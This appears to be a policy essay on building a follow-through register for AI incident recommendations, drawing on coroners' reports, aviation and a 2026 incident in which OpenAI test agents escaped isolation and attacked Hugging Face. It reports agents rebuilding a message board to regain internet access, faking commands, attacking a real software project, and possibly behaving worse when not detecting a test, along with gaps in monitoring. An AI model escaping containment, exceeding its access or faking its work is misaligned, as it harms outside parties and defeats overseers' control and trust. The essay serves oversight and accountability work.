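Annie Ashton has also proposed that an independent third party assess every betting company's algorithms, as Forrest had assessed Betfair's treatment of her husband. Independent assessment would work at least as well for AI developers. Her figures suggest why it is needed. By her account, Betfair told the inquest that 2.1% of its customers received a human interaction in 2021, whereas about 18% of gamblers have been found to be at risk. The two percentages come from different groups, but an assessor with the company's data could compare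 both rates for the same customers.

### Evidence that Google did not provide

Leo Barber was 16 when he died in November 2023. The coroner found that a suicide forum had probably reinforced his decision to end his life. In *Leo Barber*, Gritt (2025) told Google's UK business in October 2025 that Leo had registered on the forum with a Gmail address and read it on an Android phone. Gritt was concerned that vulnerable people could still reach such material.

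Gritt's other concern was the investigation itself. He had asked Ofcom to use its powers under the Online Safety Act to obtain evidence from Google about Leo's online activity, but Google provided nothing. As Gritt understood Google's position, Google LLC, an American company, held the data, and US law prohibited it from complying. Gritt took no view on whether this was correct. The police could examine Leo's activity only because his parents supplied what they believed were his usernames and passwords.

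Google had until 4 December 2025 to reply. But even a full reply from its UK business might not solve the problem, because that business may not control the data. The coroner had to write to a company within reach, and the company with the evidence was in another country. Coroners can get replies from abroad, though. In the Russell case, Walker addressed his report to California, and Meta's Irish company, which runs Instagram in the UK, answered it.

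Google had received a prevention report before. Rogers (2023) sent *Chloe Macdermott* to eight recipients, including Google and Amazon, in December 2023. Leo had died three weeks earlier, so his death isn't evidence that Google ignored that warning.

### An inquest involving ChatGPT

In March 2026 the press reported on the inquest of Luca Cella Walker, a 16-year-old from Hampshire who had used ChatGPT before he died by suicide. OECD's *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, states that ChatGPT's safeguards did not stop him from getting harmful information and that this failure directly contributed to his death. But an AI system generated that summary, and it is no substitute for a coroner's finding.

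It is unclear whether the coroner sent OpenAI a prevention report. The Chief Coroner doesn't publish every report, so one could exist without appearing online.

OpenAI would have to answer a prevention report, but it can read the monitor's entry and do nothing, because the entry isn't addressed to anyone. The law only requires a coroner to believe that the recipient may have the power to act, and OpenAI can change ChatGPT, even if the coroner may well feel that there is little he can do about a product made in California and used around the world.

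### Six days at OpenAI

No coroner has investigated anything like the July 2026 incident, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Three days later, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI had answered few of outsiders' questions. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, had posted a 13-point list.

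By the end of the month, Greenblatt was working at OpenAI's premises with two staff from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) are unusually open about the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, and both sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. METR had proposed close equivalents of six, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to that behaviour. The investigators took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

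The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to fix the problem. These were serious omissions. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. An OpenAI team had noticed some of this behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand its significance, and testing resumed. An air accident investigator would want to know why the warning had not reached them, but that question was outside the external team's remit.

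The investigators originally had two days on site. After they found gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for two days each time. The number of agent transcripts they could study rose from about 285 to about 1,300, and they revised their report substantially. They also spoke in some depth with nine of OpenAI's researchers. The return visits are a good sign of OpenAI's cooperation, but a report based on the first visit alone would have been considerably worse.

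Wijk and colleagues still could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This was a sensible precaution, but it made it impossible to repeat the behaviour and test explanations. There was also so much material that they relied heavily on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse it. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on that same model. They found no sign that it lied to them, but they could not rule it out.

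OpenAI could redact anything in the investigators' report that was not already public, a control that recipients of coroners' reports do not have. It limited quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty, when the investigators' private report had included more than 100, and removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. The investigators could describe the terms of the deal and say whether OpenAI had removed anything important without their report noting it, and they said it had not.

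A subtler and more worrying influence was the risk that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew of this risk and that it affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and there is no particular reason to doubt them. Coroners are in a different position, because they don't need a hospital's permission to investigate the next death.

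### What OpenAI promised

The outside investigators' task was to explain what the agents had done, not to recommend changes, because OpenAI's planned fixes were out of scope. OpenAI listed its own changes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day as the investigators' findings. The company committed to stronger isolation of its test environments and clearer rules on who can stop a test. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

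These measures are much better than the training courses that hospitals often recommend to themselves. Cutting a test environment off from the internet resembles removing a dangerous drug from the ward. OpenAI also published its plans about five weeks after disclosing its role, whereas recommendations in Victoria took nearly three years on average to arrive.

Checking whether AI developers follow through is harder. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists several items under "Changes made" that the company "is developing", without a completion date. OpenAI wrote that an internal group of its safety leaders and a committee of its foundation's board had reviewed the work. The committee adds a layer of oversight, but it is still part of OpenAI.

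OpenAI also reported that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company had improved its monitor using what it learned from this incident, so a different incident would be a fairer test.

METR had asked for more than it got. In late July it proposed that independent investigators be allowed to run the models involved, interview staff, search the training data and judge whether the developer's planned fixes addressed the causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Judging the planned fixes would have brought the investigation much closer to follow-through.

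### Two cases with more independence

In another July 2026 incident, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test run by an outside organisation, the UK AI Security Institute. The institute reported that no harm resulted. In October it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and Anthropic responded with its own assessment, which called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

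The institute replayed the scenario and found that newer Claude models attacked less often. It had measured the hazard itself, so it did not have to rely on Anthropic to report an improvement. But the newer models also said more often that they were being tested, so they may behave worse when they don't detect a test. The institute was also not a neutral investigator. It had run the test with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off, and those choices needed investigating too.

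The clearest example of a technology company accepting formal recommendations comes from cybersecurity rather than AI. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's email service and read the messages of senior American officials. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. According to the board's report, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, Microsoft also published an inaccurate explanation of the cause and corrected it only after the board had repeatedly asked whether it would.

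In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a committee of Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report and was acting on all 16 of the recommendations that applied to it. This was about as good a reply as a coroner could reasonably hope for. But the board had no power to inspect the work, and Microsoft's later progress reports were its own account. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board, so the people who knew what to ask Microsoft were no longer in place to do so.

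### How AI developers differ from hospitals and councils

Six differences between AI developers and coroners' usual recipients affect how far each lesson applies.

| Lesson from the earlier evidence | What strengthens it for AI | What weakens it for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A reply duty produces letters more reliably than action | Fear of lawsuits | Fixes that reach all users at once |
| An outsider should check what recipients promise | Few recipients; evidence that only the developer holds | Foreign headquarters |
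| A recommendation should set a result and a deadline, and leave the method open | Models that developers replace within months | Nothing obvious |
| Expensive changes need a regulator that can give orders | Fixes that reach all users at once | Foreign headquarters |
| A repeat warning after the promised date suggests failure | Few recipients | Models that developers replace within months |

Hospitals get sued too, but OpenAI faces an unusual number of lawsuits about the same few products. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) reported that 30 new cases concerned a single school shooting. Legal risk can encourage organisations to act, as some recipients of coroners' recommendations in Victoria said it did. It also gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove any sentence suggesting that an earlier safeguard was inadequate. OpenAI nevertheless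 admitted that it should have responded sooner to some of the signs before the Hugging Face attack. In November 2026 California sued the company, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times. The suit may be justified, but other developers will notice that it followed the admission. Rules that keep an investigator's report out of damages claims, as American law does for air accidents, would be more valuable for AI developers than for most of the organisations coroners write to.

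**Foreign headquarters** seem to affect replies less than one might expect, since Meta and Twitter both answered an English coroner. They are a bigger obstacle to getting evidence, as the Barber case shows, and to enforcing an order, as Ofcom found with the suicide forum. A large developer with British customers has more to lose than that forum did, so it would probably comply with many orders. American investigators would have much less trouble with American companies, but they would be no better placed than British investigators to deal with Chinese companies.

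Only a handful of companies develop the most capable models. One official could read every reply from them, rather than a sample, and remember what each had promised last year. Patterns would also be easier to notice than they are among hundreds of hospitals. But the small number rules out a randomised trial of whether a reply duty works, because a few companies can't form useful comparison groups. It also makes an investigator who relies on invitations dependent on keeping each company happy.

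**Evidence held by the developer.** A hospital inspector can open a cupboard and see whether a drug is still there, but nobody outside OpenAI can see whether a monitor is running on its internal tests. A developer's unsupported statement that it has acted is therefore weaker evidence than a hospital's. Outsiders can check some fixes themselves. If a company promises that its public chatbot will stop giving a certain kind of harmful answer, they can put the question to the chatbot, which is easier than visiting a hundred hospitals. They can't do this with an unreleased model, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

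Developers replace AI models within months. When OpenAI published its plans in August 2026, it was already preparing its next model, Astra. An investigator who took as long as the average Victorian coroner would be writing about software that hardly anybody still used. Even a 56-day reply could arrive after the developer had retired the model. The developer could then truthfully answer that the problem no longer existed, without showing that the successor was any better. A recommendation to keep tests isolated from the internet would still apply to the next model, but one to adjust a setting on the current model probably wouldn't. Warnings about the same hazard should count as repeats even when the model has a new name.

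A coroner who persuades one hospital to change protects that hospital's patients, while a developer that changes a chatbot can protect all its users within days. A single good recommendation or order to a developer could therefore achieve far more, but a bad one would spread just as fast. A developer could also remove a safeguard as easily as it had added it, so somebody should test the fix again after each major update.

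This difference also makes it harder to apply hospitals' ranking of safety measures, which puts reminders last. OpenAI found that using the standing instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product could reduce its models' tendency to break into other systems during the hacking test more than a hundredfold. Written instructions may therefore be a stronger measure for an AI system than for a nurse, although OpenAI's result doesn't separate their effect from that of the software. But the company had launched tens of thousands of agents, so even a hundredfold reduction could still leave some that tried to break in.

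Some developers also publish models for anyone to download. They can release a corrected version but can't update the copies people already have, so warnings about these models are most useful before release.

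## What a follow-through system for AI incidents would need

OpenAI accepted outside advice before it released gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable model, in 2025. METR (2025) reviewed the company's tests of whether a malicious user could retrain the model to help with biological or cyber attacks, and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI said which ones it had adopted and gave reasons for refusing the others, and METR compared these answers with OpenAI's published research. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. The difference may be an urgent request for clear criteria on when a model counts as highly capable, which METR considered only partly met. METR raised the request again, and OpenAI answered that it had internal thresholds for biological and chemical risks but did not share them.

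This review took place before release, so it can't show how a developer behaves after something has gone wrong. But it had a named recipient, refusals that came with reasons, and an outsider who looked at the results. Its main weaknesses were that OpenAI limited the scope to changes it could make within 14 business days, and that METR had nobody to turn to when the thresholds stayed private.

A follow-through system for AI incidents could keep the good parts of the coroners' report system and fix the weak ones. The time limits in this section are guesses, and support for the rest of the section is uneven.

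| Step | Proposed rule | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The developer comments on a draft | Evidence: coroners often lacked information that recipients had |
| Interim warning | The investigator warns at once if the hazard is live | Inference from the Hugging Face attack and aviation practice |
| Recipient | One company that can make the change | Evidence: some recommendations in New Zealand and Queensland reached nobody |
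| Reply | A decision, an action, an owner and a date | Evidence that free-form letters are vague; inference that a form would help |
| Publication | Everything except details that create a danger or a real commercial loss | Evidence from recipients' own accounts that reputation matters |
| Verification | An outsider tests the change | Inference: nobody has measured whether this increases implementation |
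| Closing | Only after a passed test or an accepted refusal | Inference from the Hugging Face attack |
| Escalation | A regulator decides in public | Mixed evidence from aviation |
| Repeats | Search by hazard, across developers and models | Evidence that raw counts mislead; inference for AI |

### Before the recommendation goes out

The investigator should send the developer a draft of the recommendations before issuing them. Many recipients of coroners' recommendations in Victoria had no chance to tell the coroner what they had already done. The health bodies that worked with HSSIB strongly agreed that recipients should help develop recommendations, partly because a recipient may have already tried the obvious fix.

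The risk is that the developer will negotiate the recommendation away. Wijk and colleagues got more data by showing OpenAI their drafts, but they also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. A sensible rule would give the developer ten working days to correct facts and explain what is infeasible. The investigator would decide the wording and publish the developer's comments with the final version. The developer shouldn't be able to exclude a recommendation because it is slow to carry out. A 14-day limit on carrying out recommendations would have ruled out the more isolated test environments that OpenAI was still building weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

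The draft must also explain why the AI system did what it did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay about investigating models' motives, points out that a model deliberately subverting its developer will get around a simple text filter, so the developer will need a stronger and more expensive safeguard. The filter might be enough if the model only misunderstood its task.

Outsiders can rarely work out the cause of an AI incident from public information. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), public incident databases usually lack an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works, because reporting is voluntary and the material may be sensitive. The developer's records need checking too. Wijk and colleagues estimated that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had faked some of the commands they appeared to run. The agents were trying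 out the technique in small, obvious ways, but an investigator should still ask for logs stored where the agents could not have edited them.

### Warning before the investigation ends

On 5 July 2026 OpenAI opened a security incident because its agents had overloaded Artifactory, the internal service they downloaded software from. The security team blocked a known route to administrator access, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board agents had been using to communicate. Testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI reports that by 8 July agents had built another message board and were back on the internet.

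The team had fixed the faults it knew about, but the hazard was that supposedly isolated agents could reach one another and the outside world through shared software. In an interim warning, the investigator should describe the hazard and state what must stop. Here, the investigator might have asked OpenAI not to restart its cybersecurity tests until somebody had tried hard and failed to get messages and internet traffic out of the test environment. The developer would reply within 72 hours. The warning would lapse after 30 days unless the investigator renewed it, so that a hasty measure didn't become permanent by accident.

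An investigator could have sent that warning in early July only after hearing about the outage, which had not yet harmed anyone outside OpenAI. Interim warnings therefore depend on reports of near misses. Wei and Heim found a consensus among researchers that companies should not be punished for reporting their own near misses. They also suggest that phased reports may suit severe AI incidents, with a short first notice and the details later.

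### One recipient and a dated answer

An AI incident can involve the developer, a business that built a product on the model, a cloud provider and whoever designed a faulty test. Each can easily say the others are responsible, as British government departments did over the suicide forums.

In the Hugging Face attack, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test written by outside researchers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board during the attack. The researchers could remove the impossible tasks from the test, but OpenAI decides which tasks to run. A recommendation to stop running them should therefore go to OpenAI, and a separate one to correct the test should go to the researchers. Each should name the legal entity that controls the system, because a local subsidiary may be unable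 to change a model or hand over its data.

The recipient would have 30 days to respond on a form. It could accept the recommendation, propose another way to achieve the same result, say that it had already acted, or refuse and give reasons. If it promised action, it would have to describe the action, name the post responsible and give a completion date. It could answer "still considering" only once, which would give it another 30 days.

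A form like this would prevent the problem in Victoria of polite letters that don't mention any action, but it wouldn't ensure that the answers were good. *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the NTSB rejected 11 of the FAA's 33 answers on the Washington collision as unacceptable.

### A weak recommendation and a better one

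Suppose an investigator has found that agents at an invented company, Larkfield AI, escaped from a hacking test much as OpenAI's did. A weak recommendation might read:

> The developer should strengthen its oversight of AI agents during testing and consider further staff training.

Larkfield could comply by holding a meeting. A stronger version would be:

> By 31 March 2027, Larkfield AI should prevent agents in its cybersecurity tests from reaching the internet or exchanging messages, unless the test plan allows it. Larkfield may choose the method. An outside team should then spend 15 working days trying to get around the restrictions, using Larkfield's most capable model and the same level of access as the agents. The measure passes if the team can neither reach the internet nor exchange messages between agents. Larkfield should repeat the test before running a more capable model.

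| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| "The developer" becomes Larkfield AI | No other company can assume responsibility or be left with it |
| "Strengthen its oversight" becomes no internet access or messages | Somebody can observe whether this is true |
| Staff training disappears | A barrier works even when staff forget, so it ranks above training |
| A date appears | "Not yet" stops being an acceptable answer in April |
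| Larkfield chooses the method | It knows its own systems better than the investigator does |
| An outside team tries to break the measure | Larkfield can fail, which it could not under the weak version |
| The team's time, access and model are stated | A half-hearted attempt would prove very little |
| The test applies to later models | The recommendation survives when Larkfield replaces the model |

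Passing would still not prove that escape was impossible. OpenAI had tested its own environment before July, but the agents got out by combining flaws nobody had known about. Fifteen days is also short, given how much thousands of agents can do in a week.

The investigator should add a rough cost and any likely side effects. NHS England's checklist for recommendations, which HSSIB's group reproduced, includes both. In this example, OpenAI gave its agents access to Artifactory so that they could install software, and a likely side effect of sealing the environment completely is that some tests would be impossible to run.

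### The public record

Each recommendation would have an entry in a public register, which anyone could search.

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Reference number | A permanent number that other investigators can cite |
| Incident and cause | What happened, why, and how confident the investigator is |
| Hazard | A standard category that doesn't depend on the model's name |
| Recipient | The legal entity, and the models affected |
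| Recommendation | The result, the deadline and the test |
| Comments on the draft | The developer's objections and what the investigator changed |
| Reply | The decision, action, owner and date |
| Start of work | Whether the action began before the recommendation arrived |
| Withheld information | What kind, why, until when, and which outsider has read it |
| Verification | Who tested the change, on which system, how hard they tried and what they found |
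| Status | Open, closed or reopened, with the date |
| Escalation | Which body is dealing with a dispute, and its decision |
| Related entries | Earlier recommendations about the same hazard |

Much of the information about the incident should already exist. The *AI Incident Response Form* from Virginia's state data office (ODGA) has spaces for the primary cause, why existing controls failed and the remedial action. HSSIB's group suggested the permanent number. The start date is needed to tell implemented recommendations from overtaken ones.

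Developers will say that some of this is secret, and sometimes they will be right. Describing an unpatched security flaw would help attackers, so the investigator should withhold the details until the developer fixes it. The hazard category, recipient, deadline and status can nearly always be public.

Claims about trade secrets are harder to judge from outside. A trusted outsider could read the withheld material and state publicly whether its absence changes the conclusions, as METR already does. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the top that no company removed anything important to the conclusions without the report noting it. These four competitors accepted the arrangement, so a developer would struggle to argue that it is unworkable.

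Developers will still keep some evidence confidential. In the gpt-oss review, OpenAI had METR remove a comparison between a draft paper and the published version because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. METR could at least disclose the removal. The private thresholds were a bigger problem, because no reader can check whether a model is below a limit that only the developer knows. The register should list an action as unverified if no outsider may see the evidence, so that a developer can keep the evidence confidential but doesn't get credit for the fix.

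Fear of lawsuits also encourages secrecy. Wei and Heim describe manufacturers that used confidential settlements and court orders to hide product defects from the public, and they warn that companies may keep fewer records if they expect a court to read them. The protection that American law gives air accident reports should therefore cover the investigator's report and the developer's reply, but not the original logs. Otherwise, a company could keep damaging evidence out of court just by giving it to the investigator.

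### Checking changes to monitoring and training

An outsider verifying a change in monitoring should first check that the monitor is switched on. Before July, OpenAI was monitoring many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations from which the attack came. A tester could take a random sample of the past month's runs from the computing records and check whether each has a matching monitoring record. This requires hardly any knowledge of AI, and it would have shown that the evaluations weren't monitored.

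The tester should then check what the monitor catches, using examples of misconduct that the developer has not seen, mixed with ordinary work to measure false alarms. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring in a similar way and found several new weaknesses.

An alert is useless if nobody responds, so a tester could send a realistic one at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and see whether staff meet OpenAI's 30-minute limit.

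Changes to training are much harder to verify, because nobody can read a model's parameters and see whether it has learned the intended behaviour. The developer could establish that it made a change by showing the tester what it added to the training and when, but the tester could only find out whether the change worked by examining how the model behaves.

OpenAI says, for example, that it is training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible. A tester could give the new model several hundred impossible tasks that it has not seen, leave a tempting way to cheat, and count how often it cheats. The old model should face the same tasks under the same conditions, because an easier test could make the new model look improved when it isn't. The register should require testers to describe what OpenAI wants described in its own guidance on outside evaluations: the safeguards in place, the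 software around the model, the methods they used to provoke it, and their budget.

If the new model never cheats in 300 runs, a true cheating rate of nearly 1% is still hard to rule out, because a model that cheats 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent runs without cheating. In a test on the scale of OpenAI's in July, with perhaps 20,000 agents, a 1% rate would mean about 200 cheats. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 clean runs. Even then, the true rate could be higher, since agents that communicate don't behave independently and a model may recognise that it is being tested. For the most dangerous behaviour, a verified change in training should supplement isolation and monitoring rather than replace them.

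The register's staff should choose the tester and pay them from a levy on developers. A tester whom the developer can't choose or dismiss would have less reason than Wijk and colleagues did to worry about future invitations.

### When to close a recommendation

Outsiders can see little of what a developer does, so the AI register needs a stricter rule for closing recommendations than the NTSB's, which relies largely on the recipient's own report. It should close a recommendation only when an outsider's test has passed or a regulator has accepted the developer's reasons for refusing. If the developer did what it promised and the test still failed, the entry should stay open and the investigator should reconsider the recommendation. HSSIB's group suggested that an ineffective recommendation might need different wording or a different recipient.

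Withdrawing the model shouldn't close the entry. The developer should have to run the test on the successor, or show that the hazard came from something specific to the old model. It should also keep a sealed copy of the old model for perhaps two years so that investigators can run it. Wijk and colleagues could not do this with the main model from the attack. A sealed copy could be stolen, so the regulator might reasonably prefer deletion for the most dangerous models.

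People can keep using downloaded copies of a model after its developer withdraws it, and OpenAI acknowledged when it released gpt-oss that it could not revoke access to such copies. In these cases, the register should keep the hazard listed as open and add recommendations addressed to the websites that host copies and the companies that run the model.

### Looking for repeats

Reference numbers and hazard categories would make repeated recommendations much easier to find. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and made new recommendations each time. In October 2025, METR (2025) made recommendations about incident tracking, extra tests and training data filtering. In March 2026, in its review concerning Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) recommended deeper investigation of whether the model knows it is being evaluated and whether it hides misaligned reasoning. In May 2026, METR (2026)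 recommended that Anthropic survey more of its staff about how they use its models, with finer response options.

These may be three sets of new problems, or some may result from earlier advice that Anthropic didn't take. A reader should be able to find out by looking up the October entries, without comparing long reports. The test for a repeat would be the same as for coroners' warnings.

The register should also be searchable across developers. Suppose Larkfield's agents escape through shared software in January and another company's agents do the same in June. Even if no warning was addressed to the second company, the investigator should ask whether it had read the January entry, and the regulator should consider a rule for every developer.

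### When the developer refuses

Escalation currently depends on who takes an interest. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions after the Hugging Face attack and asked for answers by 1 October, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The questions were reasonable, but a less famous incident might not get a senator's attention.

A routine procedure would start with public reminders like the Covid-19 Inquiry's. If the developer still had not replied 30 days after the deadline, or had refused a recommendation the investigator considered important, the case would go to a regulator. The regulator would have 90 days to order the change, accept the refusal or ask for a different measure, and would publish its reasons. Regulators can stall too, as the FAA has, so the register should show how long each case has been with the regulator, and a committee of the legislature should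 review the oldest ones every year. Where no regulator has power over AI models, the committee would have to take the cases directly.

### Who keeps the register?

A single national register would miss much of what happens, because the developer, the computers and the people harmed may all be in different countries. If every agency creates its own register, companies will fill in many similar forms that nobody can compare. Wei and Heim cite the American rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 requirements, some of which overlap.

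CSET proposed a federated system for incident reports, in which one authority sets minimum requirements that different agencies adapt. The same idea could work between countries. National investigators would keep their own entries in a common format, and an international body would run a shared index.

The OECD is an obvious candidate to run the register because it already runs an AI incident monitor. One entry, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), covers both OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents. But an AI system wrote that summary, and the OECD warns against treating the monitor's information as its official view. A register that affects companies' reputations would need human editors and a way to correct mistakes.

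The host should probably not be a regulator. NASA runs a confidential reporting scheme for the FAA in American aviation, and Wei and Heim think this helped build trust because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. But a neutral host isn't enough. NASA runs a similar scheme for railways, and only 23 of about 800 companies joined. National laws would have to make replies compulsory. A developer in a country outside the system could still ignore it, and the entry would then show that the developer had not answered.

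The country that can obtain the logs should usually lead the investigation, and countries where people were harmed should take part and add their own recommendations. This is a guess about what would work, and governments might refuse to share evidence about models they consider important to national security.

### Three fixes out of twelve recommendations

Suppose the investigator sends Larkfield 12 recommendations and every deadline has now passed.

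| Outcome | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Accepted, but Larkfield had acted before the recommendation arrived | 2 |
| Accepted, and an outsider verified new action | 3 |
| Accepted, but the new safeguard failed its test | 1 |
| Accepted, and Larkfield reports that it has acted, but no outsider has checked | 2 |
| Refused with reasons | 2 |
| Still considering | 1 |
| No reply | 1 |

Larkfield answered 11 of the 12 recommendations, a reply rate of 92%, and accepted eight, or 67%. But two of the 12 were overtaken before they were issued, so only ten could still change anything. An outsider has verified new action on three of those ten, which makes the verified implementation rate 30%.

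A regulator should watch the three-out-of-ten figure, because the other two measure what Larkfield wrote, and Larkfield can improve them without changing any computer system. The regulator should not make the 30% a target, because easier recommendations would raise it. It should read the figure together with the seven unresolved entries, which need different treatment. The failed safeguard is probably the most urgent, since staff may be relying on it. The two refusals may be sensible. Somebody should also test the two overtaken fixes, because Larkfield's claim that they are already done is still unverified.

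People who think a published reply is enough would pursue the one missing answer and the one still under consideration, then stop. This would take very little work and leave Larkfield free to run its own business, but nobody would discover that one of the safeguards doesn't work.

People who want someone to track and chase replies would follow up all seven. If each of the six live recommendations that Larkfield accepted needed a test like the one at OpenAI, which took two people three weeks, the testing would take 36 person-weeks. A large developer could easily afford that through a levy, but a small one might not be able to, and its best engineers would spend some of that time answering questions.

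Supporters of fewer and better recommendations would object that 12 was too many. They would have dropped the two overtaken ones after reading Larkfield's comments on the draft, and perhaps several others that were minor or impossible to test. Larkfield could then concentrate on the worst hazards. But a danger the investigator leaves out gets no reply and no test, and it may turn out to be the most important one.

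People who favour orders would refer the two refusals and the failed safeguard to the regulator straight away. Of the four approaches, only this one can make Larkfield pay for something it doesn't want. But it could make Larkfield's engineers more guarded in the next investigation, and if the investigator had misunderstood the cause, the regulator would enforce the wrong fix.
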